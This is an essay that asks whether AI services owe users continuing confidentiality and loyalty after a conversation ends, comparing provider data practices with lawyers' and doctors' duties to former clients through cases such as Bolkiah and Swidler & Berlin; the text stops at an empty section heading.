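# What an AI Owes a User After Their Conversation Ends: Confidentiality and Loyalty

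## What is left when a conversation with an AI ends, and what might still be owed?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to draft documents, look things up, ask for advice and talk through their troubles, and they often disclose things they would otherwise tell a lawyer, a doctor or a close friend. Some of the duties of lawyers and doctors continue after their work is over. A lawyer, for example, still may not repeat what a former client said. There is little law or philosophy on whether similar duties remain after a conversation with an AI ends, and who would have to honour them.

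*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares five consumer services and gathers survey evidence on what people tell them. In a 2024 Deloitte survey of nearly 4,000 US consumers, 62% of those who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. In a British study, 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Christakis concludes that the services feel private but that nothing like professional secrecy governs them. No large representative survey has yet measured what users believe happens to their words after they press "send", which is a problem for any argument that starts from what users expect.

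### Mara's contract

Suppose Mara runs a small firm with a business partner and asks an assistant to help her draft a contract between them. To explain the terms she wants, she mentions that she recently received a serious diagnosis and plans to leave the firm within a year. The assistant suggests a notice period and a clause on buying out a departing partner's share. Mara copies the draft and closes the window.

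Later the partner, who has signed the contract, opens an account with the same service and asks the same model how to get out of it. The company that runs the service considers using Mara's chat to train its next model. An investigator looking into the firm asks the company for the log.

Other people in Mara's story have claims too. The partner might well think she should have said before the signing that she planned to leave, and the investigator may have a good reason to ask.

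### What stops and what stays

Mara's assistant looks like one speaker on the screen. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) lists what may be behind a single chat window: trained weights, short-lived computing processes, retrieved memories, databases, safety classifiers (programs that sort messages by risk) and the software that coordinates the rest. These parts last for different lengths of time, so "the AI" is too vague a term for asking what survives a conversation.

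A *session* is one conversation between a user and an AI, from its first message to its last. The *model* is the trained network, a large set of fixed numbers called weights, and the same weights serve many sessions at once. An *instance* is the model running on one conversation, working only from that conversation and whatever the software loads alongside it. The *character* is the stable personality and declared values that a developer trains a model to present under one name. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and holds the records. An *operator*, when there is one, is a business that builds its own product on a provider's model and sets the model's instructions.

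When Mara closes the window, her instance is no longer running. Even during the chat, it ran only while producing a reply. The software connects the replies by feeding the text so far back into the model with each new message. This makes the end of a session less definite than the end of a phone call. If Mara reopens the saved chat next month and types another line, the conversation picks up where it stopped. An essay in Lawfare compares the interval to dreamless sleep rather than death, but adds that if nobody ever sends another prompt, the sleep was the end. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a user's interlocutor is a virtual entity that belongs to a conversation's memory thread, rather than the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, Mara's interlocutor would last roughly as long as her chat.

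Mara's conversation leaves the model's weights unchanged. Training takes place offline, in periodic runs, as Christakis explains, so her chat can affect a model only if the provider later puts it into training data. The instance that answers her partner has the same weights as the one that answered her. Unless a shared account or memory connects the two, it has no record of what she said and cannot reveal it. Training on her chat would weaken that assurance somewhat, since models can reproduce distinctive passages from their training data, although Christakis finds few publicly documented cases in which a mainstream chatbot has repeated someone's identifiable private chat.

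Most of Mara's conversation survives in the provider's records. The fullest record is the log, which contains the complete text of the exchange. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a saved chat stays on the account until the user deletes it. The company then schedules the chat for permanent deletion, unless security or legal obligations require keeping it longer or the company has already separated it from the account and the user's identity.

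Many services also save short notes about a user, called memory, and load them into that user's later conversations. Memory is on by default for consumer plans, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Anthropic says the notes cover things such as a user's role, projects and the people in their work and life, but leave out health unless the user chooses otherwise. The software adds these notes during the chat, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic updates Claude's memory to enhance customization and protect sensitive topics* (2026), so they would exist before Mara closed the window. The log contains everything she discussed, but under those settings her diagnosis should stay out of memory, while the contract and the partner's name might go in. Her plan to leave is harder to classify because it is ordinary professional context but also what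 she would least like the partner to see.

Conversations also leave traces that users rarely see. Automated systems look for breaches of a provider's rules, and the provider may keep the text of flagged chats and their risk scores for years, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. A contract draft is unlikely to be flagged, but a person might still read it. OpenAI lets authorised staff and contractors open chats to investigate abuse, give support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. Google's reviewers judge whether replies were poor or harmful and suggest better ones. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), the chats they have reviewed are kept even after the user deletes them. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, but this offers less protection when the text itself mentions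 a firm, a partner and an illness.

Finally, there are training copies. If a user withdraws permission, Anthropic stops using her chats for future training, but it does not undo training that is already in progress or finished. If the provider in Mara's case goes ahead with training, she cannot take her words back out.

A human lawyer's recollections, files and duties all rest with one person or firm, but Mara's are scattered. The instance that took part in the conversation keeps nothing, and the records belong to a company whose staff may never have read them.

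### The duties that might survive

A *duty of confidentiality* is a duty not to reveal what a person disclosed in trust, or not to use it against them. Privilege is narrower. It is a rule of evidence that lets a person keep certain communications out of court. A friend who promises to keep Mara's diagnosis secret owes her confidentiality, but a court could still make that friend testify. The law professor Ira Robbins argues that a privilege for AI chats would be premature, because existing privileges rest on fiduciary duties, confidentiality safeguards and accountability structures. Even without such a privilege, Mara could still rightly expect confidentiality.

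A *duty of loyalty* is a duty to serve a person's interests, or at least not to act against them or exploit one's position at their expense. The first requires much more than the second. Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), quotes the usual legal formula that agents, people who act on another's behalf, must act for the principal's benefit "in all matters connected with the agency relationship". The formula is broad, but it ties the duty to a relationship and does not settle what remains when that relationship ends.

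A *fiduciary* is someone who holds discretion over another's interests and must exercise it loyally, as a trustee does. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, adds that the fiduciary must have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other person's interest, and that the other person must reasonably rely on that. Discretion alone is not enough, since employers have it over their employees without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary can breach this duty without causing harm. In Lange's example, a trustee who puts trust money into a venture from which she profits has done wrong even if the venture succeeds. A former user who could establish a fiduciary duty would therefore not need to prove a loss. The law does not currently extend fiduciary duty to conversational AI, as *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) notes, so anyone who claims such a duty exists is making a moral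 argument or proposing a change in the law.

The last term, *agent-relative duty*, comes from moral philosophy. It means a duty that a particular agent has because of that agent's own relations or acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* gives the example of Peter, who could buy Mary a dinner that she would enjoy. Anyone who could give her that pleasure has some reason to do so. Peter has a further reason because he is her friend. Paul is not her friend, so he lacks that reason no matter how easily he could pay.

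The distinction matters for Mara because even a stranger who found her log on a train would have a reason not to share the diagnosis, since publicity could hurt her. If that is the only reason anyone has, the conversation itself created no duty, and it makes no difference that it has ended. A *residual duty* arises from a relationship and still binds after the relationship has ended, so it has to bind someone because Mara confided in them or because they undertook to help her. That someone must be identifiable, which is difficult when the parts of an AI service are scattered.

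### Four things Mara might object to

The simplest complaint is about disclosure. The provider might hand over the log, or a reviewer might recognise the firm and tell a friend. Mara can object as soon as someone learns what she said in confidence, even if nothing bad follows. The strength of her objection depends on who learned it and why, such as whether that person was an investigator with a court order or a gossip.

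She might also object that someone used the information against her, which can happen without any disclosure. Christakis reports that OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and that past chats and stored memories help select them for users who have personalisation and memory switched on. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, so a confided fact can influence what a user sees without any outsider learning it. Whether that counts as use *against* the user depends on what is advertised. An expensive loan offered to someone who has just described a frightening diagnosis is a stronger case than a reminder about office software.

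Training on the chat is hard to call a breach of either confidentiality or loyalty. If the new model never outputs anything identifiable, the provider has disclosed nothing, and making the model slightly better at partnership contracts is hardly acting against Mara. She may still dislike that her words improved the tool her partner is now using.

The partner's request raises the complaint that the AI is helping Mara's opponent. The instance that looks for a way out of the contract has no access to Mara's chat, so it neither reveals nor uses her secrets. It reads the text the partner pastes in and points to a weak clause, which the same model may have written. If this wrongs Mara, the reason has to be loyalty rather than confidentiality. Many people would object if a human lawyer drafted a contract for one side and then attacked it for the other, but it is much less clear that they should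 object when an AI does this.

Neglect differs from the others because it consists in doing nothing. Suppose the provider discovers months later that its model has been drafting buyout clauses with a serious mistake in them, and nobody tells Mara. Her complaint is that someone should still have been looking after her interests, even though no one exposed her or worked against her. This is the most demanding of the four complaints, and it conflicts with the first, because to warn Mara the provider would have to keep her log, search it and connect it to her. Lange sees the same difficulty in a duty to watch for harm to users, because the company must build the means to observe them more closely, which is itself a form of power over them.

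Someone can consistently accept one of these complaints and reject another. They might hold that Mara's secrets must be kept permanently but that nobody owes her a warning, or that the partner may receive any help that doesn't draw on Mara's chat.

### Does a duty survive, and whose would it be?

Mara's case raises two separate questions. Does any duty to her survive the end of the session? If so, who has it: the finished conversation, the model, the character or the company? A convincing argument that a duty survives could still fail to help her, because a duty protects nobody if nothing can bear it. Conversely, a privacy statute or the provider's own terms might require the company to delete her log. That would be worth having, but it would not show that her conversation had created any duty of confidence or loyalty.

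Little work addresses either question directly. Lange comes close, and places the fiduciary duties on the developer or whoever else controls the system. But Lange focuses on long relationships, in which people return to an assistant over weeks or months and come to rely on it, so Mara's single drafting session might not qualify. Lange writes that the duties "may bind for the relationship's duration" and leaves conflicts between users' interests for later work. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) considers an agent that represents a user against an adversarial stranger. The agent's instructions forbid it to reveal private information or even hint that such information exists, and they cover the period when it is still acting for the user. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* proposes a fiduciary assistant that would have to refrain from sharing, selling or exploiting a user's information in harmful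 ways. By implication, this duty outlasts the chat, because the information still exists afterward.

Most of the argument therefore has to rely on comparisons with former clients, former patients, people whose trustee has stepped down, and former friends, though none fits exactly. A lawyer remembers the old client, can turn away a new one, and has a licence to lose, and it is unclear which of these facts the lawyer's duties depend on. The professions are the best place to begin because they have had to write down what they owe to people they no longer serve.

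## What do lawyers, doctors and therapists owe people they no longer serve?

A US lawyer who finished a client's case ten years ago still may not repeat what the client said. But if the lawyer now finds a serious mistake in the old file, the ethics rules do not require telling the client. Much of what professionals owe people they no longer serve follows this pattern, in which restraints such as confidentiality continue but most duties to help end.

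American lawyers have unusually detailed rules on what they owe former clients. The American Bar Association (ABA), a private body, publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which bind lawyers once a state adopts them, usually with small changes. A lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise.

### What a lawyer may not do to a former client

While a lawyer is working for a client, Rule 1.6 forbids the lawyer to reveal any information relating to the work unless the client gives informed consent, the disclosure is an implied part of doing the job, or one of a short list of special reasons applies, such as preventing a death. According to the official comments in the Supreme Court of Missouri's *Confidentiality of Information* (1985), that state's version of the rule, the protection covers not only what the client confided but everything relating to the work, "whatever its source".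 If Mara had used a lawyer who learned of her illness from a neighbour while drafting the contract, the lawyer would have to keep quiet about that too.

The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.9 Duties to Former Clients* is close to the ABA's model rule. A lawyer may not reveal information about the earlier work, use that information to the former client's disadvantage, or represent someone else against the former client in the same or a substantially related matter. The former client can waive the last ban by giving informed consent in writing.

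The ban on revealing confidences is as strict after the work ends as it was during it. The North Carolina State Bar's *Myth Busters* reads Rule 1.6 as making no distinction between current and former clients, so a lawyer's original duty of secrecy never ends. It rejects the common view that Rule 1.6 protects current clients and Rule 1.9 then extends that protection to former ones.

Lawyers may use what they learned from a former client if this does the client no harm, and even harmful use is allowed once the information has become "generally known". Under the ABA ethics committee's Formal Opinion 479 (2017), which Lawyers Mutual of Kentucky's *Are You Sure You Understand the Difference Between When It Is OK* summarises, information is generally known if the public in the relevant area, or people in the client's trade, widely recognise it. Being in a courthouse file that anyone could read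 is not enough. The exception lets lawyers use the information but not disclose it. If word spread through Mara's industry that she planned to leave, her former lawyer might be free to act on that knowledge but still could not confirm it to a reporter.

Courts have not always been so strict. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers' Duty of Confidentiality, Part V* (2014) contrasts two decisions on what counts as "generally known". In 1993, a federal court in Pennsylvania included old magazine articles and court pleadings because a member of the public could get them. In 2013, a court in Virginia held that the phrase does not mean "information that someone can find", and disqualified a law firm. The stricter reading matters more as search improves, because software can now find a great deal that hardly anyone knows.

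Lawyers once faced stricter rules on using clients' information. According to Bloomberg Law, the ABA's 1969 code required a client's consent before a lawyer used a secret for the lawyer's own advantage or a third party's, even if the client wasn't harmed. This presumably covered former clients too. The current rule covers only uses that disadvantage the client, although an ABA opinion from 2000 leaves it unclear whether lawyers may profit from a former client's information when the client loses nothing. If lawyers' rules applied to AI providers, a provider that used old chats to select advertisements would face the same uncertainty. The 1969 code would have required the user's consent, whereas under the current wording the user would have to show that the advertisement disadvantaged them.

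Training on chats also has a partial counterpart in legal practice. The *Restatement (Third) of the Law Governing Lawyers*, an influential scholarly summary of US law, does not count legal knowledge gained while serving a client as confidential. A lawyer who devises a clever clause for one client may use the idea for another, even in an unrelated matter against the first client, provided this reveals no client confidences. A model that learns a better way to draft notice periods from thousands of chats resembles a lawyer gaining experience. The comparison is weaker for the copying this learning requires, because a lawyer gains experience without handing the client's file to a training team.

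A lawyer is freer to act against a former client than against a current one. Without consent, a lawyer may not act against a current client even in an unrelated case. After the work ends, the ban covers only the same matter or a substantially related one. According to the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, two matters are substantially related if they involve the same transaction or dispute, or if there is a substantial risk that facts a lawyer would normally have learned in the first would materially help the new client in the second. For example, a lawyer who learned a businessperson's private finances while representing them may not represent that person's spouse in the divorce. A lawyer who obtained environmental permits for a shopping centre may not help neighbours oppose its rezoning on environmental grounds, but may defend one of its tenants against eviction for unpaid rent.

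Former clients do not have to disclose their secrets to prove that their lawyer knows them. A court can infer what the lawyer probably knows from the kind of work the lawyer did. This inference would be much less reliable with an AI, since a request for help with a contract may contain a medical history or nothing personal at all. Someone would have to read the log to find out.

Under this part of Rule 1.9, lawyers owe former clients some loyalty as well as confidentiality. Some Australian judges have also recognized a continuing duty of loyalty, but the English courts have declined to. The rule is much narrower than a general ban on opposing former clients. The comments explain that other people need a reasonable choice of lawyers, and that lawyers need to be able to change firms and take on new work.

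### One conversation with a lawyer nobody hires

Mara had one conversation, got a draft and left without hiring anyone, so the nearest rule for her may be Rule 1.18, which covers people who consult a lawyer about possibly becoming a client. Even if they never speak again, the lawyer may not use or reveal what such a person says, except as Rule 1.9 would allow for a former client. According to the comments in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 1.18 Duties to Prospective Client* (2005), the duty exists however brief the first meeting was.

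An Ohio case shows how seriously a court can take this. In April 2010, federal agents raided Edward Rife's home during a drug investigation and seized Ohio State University football memorabilia. Rife discussed his case with a lawyer, Christopher Cicero, for about an hour and a half. The next morning, Cicero emailed the university's football coach details of what Rife owned, and later that day he told the coach what prison term prosecutors had offered Rife. Cicero also wrote that Rife might yet hire him. Rife had not asked Cicero to keep the conversation secret but had assumed he would.

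Cicero argued that the information was generally known. In *Disciplinary Counsel v. Cicero*, Lanzinger (2012), writing for the Ohio Supreme Court, agreed that the raid was generally known but found that the emails contained specifics Cicero could have learned only from Rife. The court suspended him for a year. He had been suspended before, and the disciplinary board had found that he acted out of self-importance and that the disclosure exposed Rife's family to harassment. Two judges wanted a lighter penalty but agreed that he had broken the rule. Lanzinger justified the protection on the grounds that people have to meet lawyers before hiring them, and lawyers often need sensitive facts to decide whether to take a case.

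The rule does not protect everyone who sends a lawyer a message. Under the comments published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a consultation has probably taken place if the lawyer specifically invited information about a possible case without giving clear and understandable warnings that limit the lawyer's obligations. Someone who sends their story unprompted, after seeing an advertisement that only lists the lawyer's experience and contact details, is not protected.

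By that test, Mara's chat looks much more like a consultation than an unsolicited letter. The service gave her a box to type in, and an assistant that asks what terms she wants is inviting the facts behind them. The provider could reply that its privacy notice warned her. Whether the warning was clear enough depends on what users understand, and the British study that Christakis cites counts against the provider. A lawyer can also ask a prospective client to agree in advance that nothing said will prevent the lawyer from representing someone else. The agreement can even let the lawyer use the information later, if it says so expressly. But the client's consent must be informed, which means the lawyer has to explain the risks and the alternatives. Clicking "accept" on a long set of terms would not normally meet that standard.

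Prospective clients get less protection than former clients in one respect, because the lawyer may later act against them, even in the same matter, unless they told the lawyer something that could significantly harm them. If they did, the lawyer's colleagues may still take the case if the lawyer took care to learn no more than necessary, the firm keeps that lawyer off the case, and it promptly notifies the prospective client in writing. Mara's plan to leave her firm would probably count as harmful information in a dispute over the buyout clause.

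The comparison also understates Mara's claim to protection. A first talk with a lawyer usually comes before the work, and the comments justify the weaker protection partly by the talk's limited length and depth. Mara's single session included all the work. She disclosed her reasons, received a finished draft and relied on it, so she was closer to a client than to someone shopping for a lawyer.

### Death and other time limits

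A lawyer's duty of confidentiality does not expire, and in *Swidler & Berlin v. United States* (1998) the US Supreme Court held that the narrower attorney-client privilege also survives the client's death. Vincent Foster, a White House lawyer, met a private attorney in July 1993 to discuss possible investigations into the firing of White House travel staff, and the attorney took notes. Nine days later Foster killed himself. The Independent Counsel, a specially appointed prosecutor, later demanded the notes for a criminal investigation, and an appeals court held that their importance might outweigh a dead client's interest in secrecy. The Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three.

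Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned, in the opinion reproduced on FindLaw, that people speak more frankly to a lawyer if they know their words will stay secret even after they die. Clients may worry about their reputation or about harm to friends and family, and many, including owners of small businesses, confide things that have nothing to do with crime. He also rejected letting courts weigh the importance of the information afterwards, because clients would not know when they spoke whether it would stay secret. In dissent, Justice O'Connor argued that disclosure can do far less damage to a client who has died, and that secrecy may be intolerable if, say, the dead client had confessed to a crime for which someone else is on trial. Rehnquist conceded that the evidence on whether clients would hold back was "scant and inconclusive", so the ruling rests on long practice and a plausible guess about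 human behaviour.

Doctors make a similar commitment. The World Medical Association's *Declaration of Geneva* (1948), a pledge for physicians, includes a promise to respect a patient's secrets "even after the patient has died". The original text also included a promise to respect secrets, but the Association added the words about death in a later revision.

American law protects health records for a fixed period rather than permanently. The federal Privacy Rule covers identifiable health information for 50 years after a person dies. The US health department's *Health Information of Deceased Individuals* explains the limit as a compromise between the privacy of surviving relatives and the needs of historians, biographers and archivists. This reason depends on how many people could still be hurt, which falls over time, whereas Rehnquist's requires permanent secrecy so that people feel reassured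 when they speak.

The best-known time limit for psychologists is on sexual relationships with former patients, which the American Psychological Association's ethics code forbids for at least two years after therapy ends. Even then, the code allows them only in the most unusual circumstances, and the psychologist must show that there has been no exploitation, given factors such as the length and intensity of the therapy, how it ended and the patient's present mental state. A patient's trust in a therapist, and the therapist's influence over the patient, continue after the last appointment, so the code restricts the therapist's conduct even when no confidential information is at risk.

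Mara's situation is the reverse of Foster's case, in which the client died and the lawyer remained. The instance she talked to has stopped running, while she and her records remain. The ABA's 1969 code addressed a similar situation. It advised lawyers to arrange for clients' secrets to be protected after the lawyer's death, disability or retirement, for instance by having the papers returned, passed to another lawyer or destroyed, with the client's wishes as a dominant consideration. Bloomberg Law notes that this was the only provision in that code specifically about former clients. Under the provision, a secret stays protected after the lawyer who heard it is gone, so someone has to decide who will look after the file.

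### Help mostly stops

A lawyer's duty to keep a client informed ends with the representation. At that point, Model Rule 1.16(d) requires only reasonable steps to protect the client's interests, such as giving notice, allowing time to find another lawyer, handing over papers and refunding unearned fees.

The difference between what lawyers owe current and former clients is clearest when the lawyer has made a mistake. In Formal Opinion 481 (2018), the ABA committee concluded that a lawyer must tell a current client about a material error, one that is reasonably likely to harm the client or would reasonably make the client consider leaving. If the lawyer discovers the same error after the work is over, the rules don't require disclosure. In *Disclosing errors*, Humiston (2019) explains that the duty comes from Rule 1.4, on communicating with clients, which covers only current ones. Humiston,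 who then directed Minnesota's lawyer discipline office, describes contacting a former client about an error as "a matter of choice, not ethics", though a lawyer may have good reasons to do it, including the chance to limit the damage.

Suppose Mara's buyout clause contains a serious mistake. Her lawyer would have to tell her about it if they spotted it while still working for her, but not if they spotted it a year after the work ended, even though the clause would be just as dangerous to her. This uncomfortable result comes more from the text of Rule 1.4 than from any argument that former clients no longer need the information.

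The committee came closer to requiring help in January 2026, when it concluded in Formal Opinion 520 that a lawyer must sometimes answer questions from a former client or the client's new lawyer. This duty applies only if the lawyer learned the information during the representation, it is unavailable elsewhere, it is important to the client's interests in the same matter, and answering is reasonably practicable. The ABA Journal's *Lawyers must provide information to former clients, but there are limits* describes one of the committee's examples, in which a lawyer who handled the sale of a business has to explain to the client's new lawyer why the contract left out certain terms. In another example, a litigator investigating a possible malpractice claim asks the client's former lawyer about a completed deal. The former lawyer may decline because the claim is a different matter.

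The duty is light even where it applies. The Law for Lawyers Today's *What lawyers owe former clients after representation ends* (2026) points out that lawyers need not refresh their memory, write anything, give legal advice or gather new facts. Handing over the file is usually enough. An AI service could meet most of this standard by letting users reopen and export their chats, since the log contains nearly everything the user and the AI exchanged.

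Desteian (2026), in the legal ethics column *Quandaries & Quagmires*, doubts that the two opinions are consistent. In 2018 the committee reasoned that Rule 1.16(d) covers only steps taken when the work ends or soon afterwards, and so could not support a permanent duty to report errors. In 2026 it used the same rule to require lawyers to answer later questions, without explaining why they should not also have to convey a material error. Desteian also considers the authorities for the new duty weak. One is a Wisconsin case that relied on Rule 1.4, which the committee says stops applying when the representation ends.

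The two positions can be partly reconciled. Opinion 520 covers a former client who asks a question, which the lawyer can answer in a few minutes and be done. A duty to report errors would require the lawyer to keep reviewing finished work and to contact the former client unprompted. But this difference does not explain why a lawyer who already knows about a mistake may stay silent.

Medicine has a related dispute, most visibly in genetics, over whether clinics should recontact past patients with new findings. A laboratory may tell a patient that a gene variant is of uncertain significance, and researchers may establish years later that it causes disease. The patient could benefit greatly from knowing and may have no other way to find out. But clinics would have to keep reviewing old results, trace people who have moved, and contact some who would rather not hear. In 2019 the European Society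 of Human Genetics recommended that clinics recontact patients with clinically significant news where possible, but it treated this as a responsibility shared among clinicians, laboratories and patients, and stressed that services have limited resources.

The contrast with Opinion 481 is odd, because a lawyer who made a mistake seems to have a stronger reason to speak than a geneticist who did nothing wrong and merely has new information. Yet geneticists are the ones discussing a duty to contact former patients. This is probably partly because an untreated illness can kill, and partly because a lawyer who reports an error may be sued.

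Cost is a weaker excuse for an AI provider than for a clinic, because the provider can reach most account holders with one message. It also does not need to search anyone's logs. It could tell all its users that contracts drafted between two dates may contain a faulty buyout clause, and Mara would recognise that hers might be affected without the company having to identify her. Sending this notice is a much smaller burden than continuing to look after each former user.

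Warning a former client about a data breach is a form of help, but it is also tied to the duty of confidentiality. In Formal Opinion 483, the ABA committee required lawyers to notify current clients, but not former ones, when a breach exposes their information. *Lawyers May Need to Inform Former Clients of Data Breaches* (Mattson, 2021) reports that Maine's ethics commission disagreed, concluding that the state's own rules require lawyers to notify former clients too. Maine has the stronger argument. Lawyers still have a duty to protect a former client's file, and a warning helps limit the damage when they fail, so they should have to give one.

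### Which of the reasons apply to an AI user?

Courts and rule-makers most often justify professional secrecy by saying that it encourages candour. The Supreme Court of Missouri adds in its comments that the public benefits too, because clients who speak fully get sound advice, almost all of them follow it, and so the law is upheld. AI users also get better answers when they give more facts. But people already tell chatbots a great deal without professional secrecy, so it is hard to argue that their candour depends on it. Some may be frank only because they misunderstand the risks, and might say much less after a well-publicised leak. Nobody has measured how secrecy affects candour any better for AI users than for Foster's generation of clients.

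Another version of the argument does not depend on predicting behaviour. Rife had already talked when Cicero betrayed him, and the betrayal was wrong because Cicero had let him speak in the belief that it was safe. A provider that invites confidences through a friendly, private-looking chat window could wrong its users in the same way. This reason applies to AI users now, though it gets weaker the more plainly the provider tells people what it does with their words.

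Dependence applies to some users more than others. Mara could not easily judge whether the buyout clause was sound, just as she could not have judged one written by a lawyer. That is a strong reason for care during the session and some reason to warn her about a faulty clause. It is less of a reason for restraints like those psychologists accept because of the influence they build up over months of therapy. Mara spent only one evening drafting with the AI, so she is not in the position of a therapy patient, though someone who has talked to the same AI character every night for a year may be.

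Preventing exploitation is the reason that most easily extends to AI. It applies whenever someone has gained information or influence through another person's trust and could now profit from it to that person's detriment. This includes a provider that stores Mara's diagnosis and sells advertising, whether or not it holds a professional licence. The instance that drafted her contract has stopped running and has nothing to gain, so this reason doesn't apply to it.

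Licensing matters more for how strict the rules are and who enforces them. Lawyers must keep even harmless facts about former clients secret, partly because each leak makes it harder for people to trust the next lawyer. A profession that controls entry and can expel members can demand this secrecy from all of them. It can also limit who may give legal advice, so people with legal trouble often have little choice but to confide in one of its members. Chatbot providers have no common disciplinary body, and their users can often do without them.

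Unlicensed people come under these rules only through someone with a licence. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *§ 3-501.9. Duties to former clients* bars a lawyer from knowingly letting a paralegal, secretary or messenger help with a case if that person learned an opponent's relevant secrets while working for the opponent's former lawyer, unless the opponent consents. Without consent, the firm must keep the employee away from the case. If the rule is broken, the state disciplines the lawyer, because the employee has no licence. A law firm that uses an AI to draft contracts can be held responsible for it in much the same way, but Mara went to the AI directly, without a lawyer.

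## Does loyalty outlast the relationship, or only the duty to keep secrets?

Model Rule 1.9 forbids American lawyers from opposing a former client in the same matter. English and Australian judges disagree about whether the general law on fiduciaries forbids it too. Mara's position is closer to the cases those judges decided, because nobody has written an equivalent of Rule 1.9 for AI providers. Any loyalty that someone still owes her has to come from general principles about people who take charge of another person's affairs.

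### Prince Jefri's accountants

The accounting firm KPMG had audited the Brunei Investment Agency, which managed the country's reserves, since 1983. For many years the agency's chairman was Prince Jefri, the Sultan's youngest brother. Between 1996 and 1998 KPMG also worked for the prince personally, mostly on a major lawsuit. According to the House of Lords' *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (1998), the firm charged about £4.6 million for the work of 168 people, and learned what he owned, where it was and which companies held it.

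The lawsuit settled in March 1998, and KPMG finished all its work for the prince by mid-May. He had meanwhile lost the Sultan's favour. In July the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds, an investigation that might lead to civil or even criminal proceedings against him. KPMG's partners decided they had no conflict of interest because he had stopped being a client more than two months earlier. They did not tell him about the new job or ask for his consent.

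KPMG set up an information barrier. Nobody who held the prince's confidential information could join the new team, which had about 50 members. In London, the team worked in a restricted room in another building and used separate file servers. KPMG deleted the earlier project's electronic files, and its solicitors held the paper ones. But 11 members of the new team had once done some work for the prince, though KPMG said none of them knew anything confidential. The solicitors also could not trace 23 people who had worked for him and since left the firm.

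The prince asked for an injunction, a court order forbidding KPMG to continue. A judge granted it, the Court of Appeal lifted it, and the House of Lords restored it. Lord Millett, who gave the leading speech, held that a solicitor's fiduciary relationship with a client ends with the retainer, the agreement to act for the client. After that, the solicitor's only duty to the former client is to keep their information confidential. The Lords held KPMG to the same standard because it had done work that solicitors usually do.

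The Federal Court of Australia's *Waiviata Pty Ltd v New Millenium Publications Pty Ltd* (2002) quotes Lord Millett's two-part test. The former client must show that the adviser holds confidential information which the client has not agreed to disclose, and that the information is or may be relevant to a new matter in which the new client's interests are or may be opposed to the former client's. Goubran (2006) explains in *Conflicts of Duty* that the adviser must then prove that the information will not reach the people working for the new client. The risk of disclosure must be real but need not be substantial.

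KPMG could not prove this. The case summary *Conflicts of Duty with former Client* says it had set up its barrier for the occasion, within a single department. Staff there moved from project to project, and CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) quotes the judgment as saying that it is very difficult to stop people in such a department from accidentally revealing information. Barriers could still work in principle, but only if they were an established part of a firm's structure. Accountancy Age's *Big Five* (1999) took this to mean physically separate departments and even separate dining areas, and reported that experts privately thought the requirement almost impossible to meet in forensic accounting. Lord Hope explained that the rule was strict because, after a leak, the client may never be able to prove who passed on what.

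Under *Bolkiah*, therefore, former clients are owed a narrow duty, but courts protect it strongly. Lord Hope traced the court's power to principles covering all work that involves a confidential relationship between client and adviser, which could include an AI provider's work. Later courts have been more cautious. LexBlog reports that in a dispute involving a company called Glencairn, the court was reluctant to apply the strict approach where there was a duty of confidence but no solicitor-client relationship, and the party seeking the injunction had to prove the risk. Mara would probably have to do the same, which would be hard when only the provider knows who has opened her log. It is also unclear whether separate sessions without shared memory would count as an adequate barrier.

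The English Court of Appeal took the same view of loyalty in *Attorney-General v Blake*. George Blake, a British intelligence officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, published his memoirs decades later, and the government tried to take his royalties. The court said it recognised no fiduciary obligation that continues after the relationship that produced it ends. A former employer could not demand undivided loyalty, although a duty of confidence would survive. The House of Lords later made Blake give up the money, but only because he had broken a contractual promise not to publish, which still bound him after he left the job.

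### A law firm changes sides

Three years after *Bolkiah*, a court in the Australian state of Victoria heard a case about a much cruder change of sides. A law firm had acted for a company called Look Software since its incorporation, including in disputes with Spincode, a shareholder that was quarrelling with other shareholders. The firm then wrote to Look Software on Spincode's behalf, raising the possibility of winding the company up and hinting at legal action if it did not settle. When Look Software expressed surprise, the solicitors replied that they had never acted for it, a reply Justice Brooking called "remarkable and reprehensible".

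The Victorian Court of Appeal upheld an injunction against the firm. The risk that the firm would misuse confidential information was enough to decide the case, but Brooking went further. He accepted that a solicitor has no active duties once the retainer ends, and asked why loyalty should not still leave an "abiding negative obligation", a lasting ban on opposing the client in the matter the solicitor had handled. Such a ban seemed fair and just to him. One of the other two judges reserved his opinion, and the other called the argument compelling without adopting it.

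Brooking's question exposes a gap in Lord Millett's reasoning. Lord Millett argued that a solicitor has no obligation to advance a former client's interests, but it doesn't follow that the solicitor is free to attack the client. Zhou (2024), in *Terminating Fiduciary Obligations*, adds that Prince Jefri had sued only over confidential information, so Lord Millett's remarks on loyalty arguably went beyond what the case required. The same is true of Brooking's remarks, so both sides rely on statements that their courts did not need to make.

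*Holdsworth*, an earlier Victorian case, shows what loyalty can add to the duty to keep secrets. A lawyer had acted for the parties to a joint venture when they arranged financing, and later acted for one of them in a dispute over whether that arrangement had changed the venture's terms. The court was not satisfied that he had learned any secrets, because the information he had received was publicly available, but it still stopped him from acting. Goubran explains that the lawyer had set up a legal structure for both clients and was now dismantling it for one of them. Mara could say nearly the same of the AI that drafted her buyout clause and then argued against it, if the two instances count as one adviser.

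### A dispute about loyalty alone

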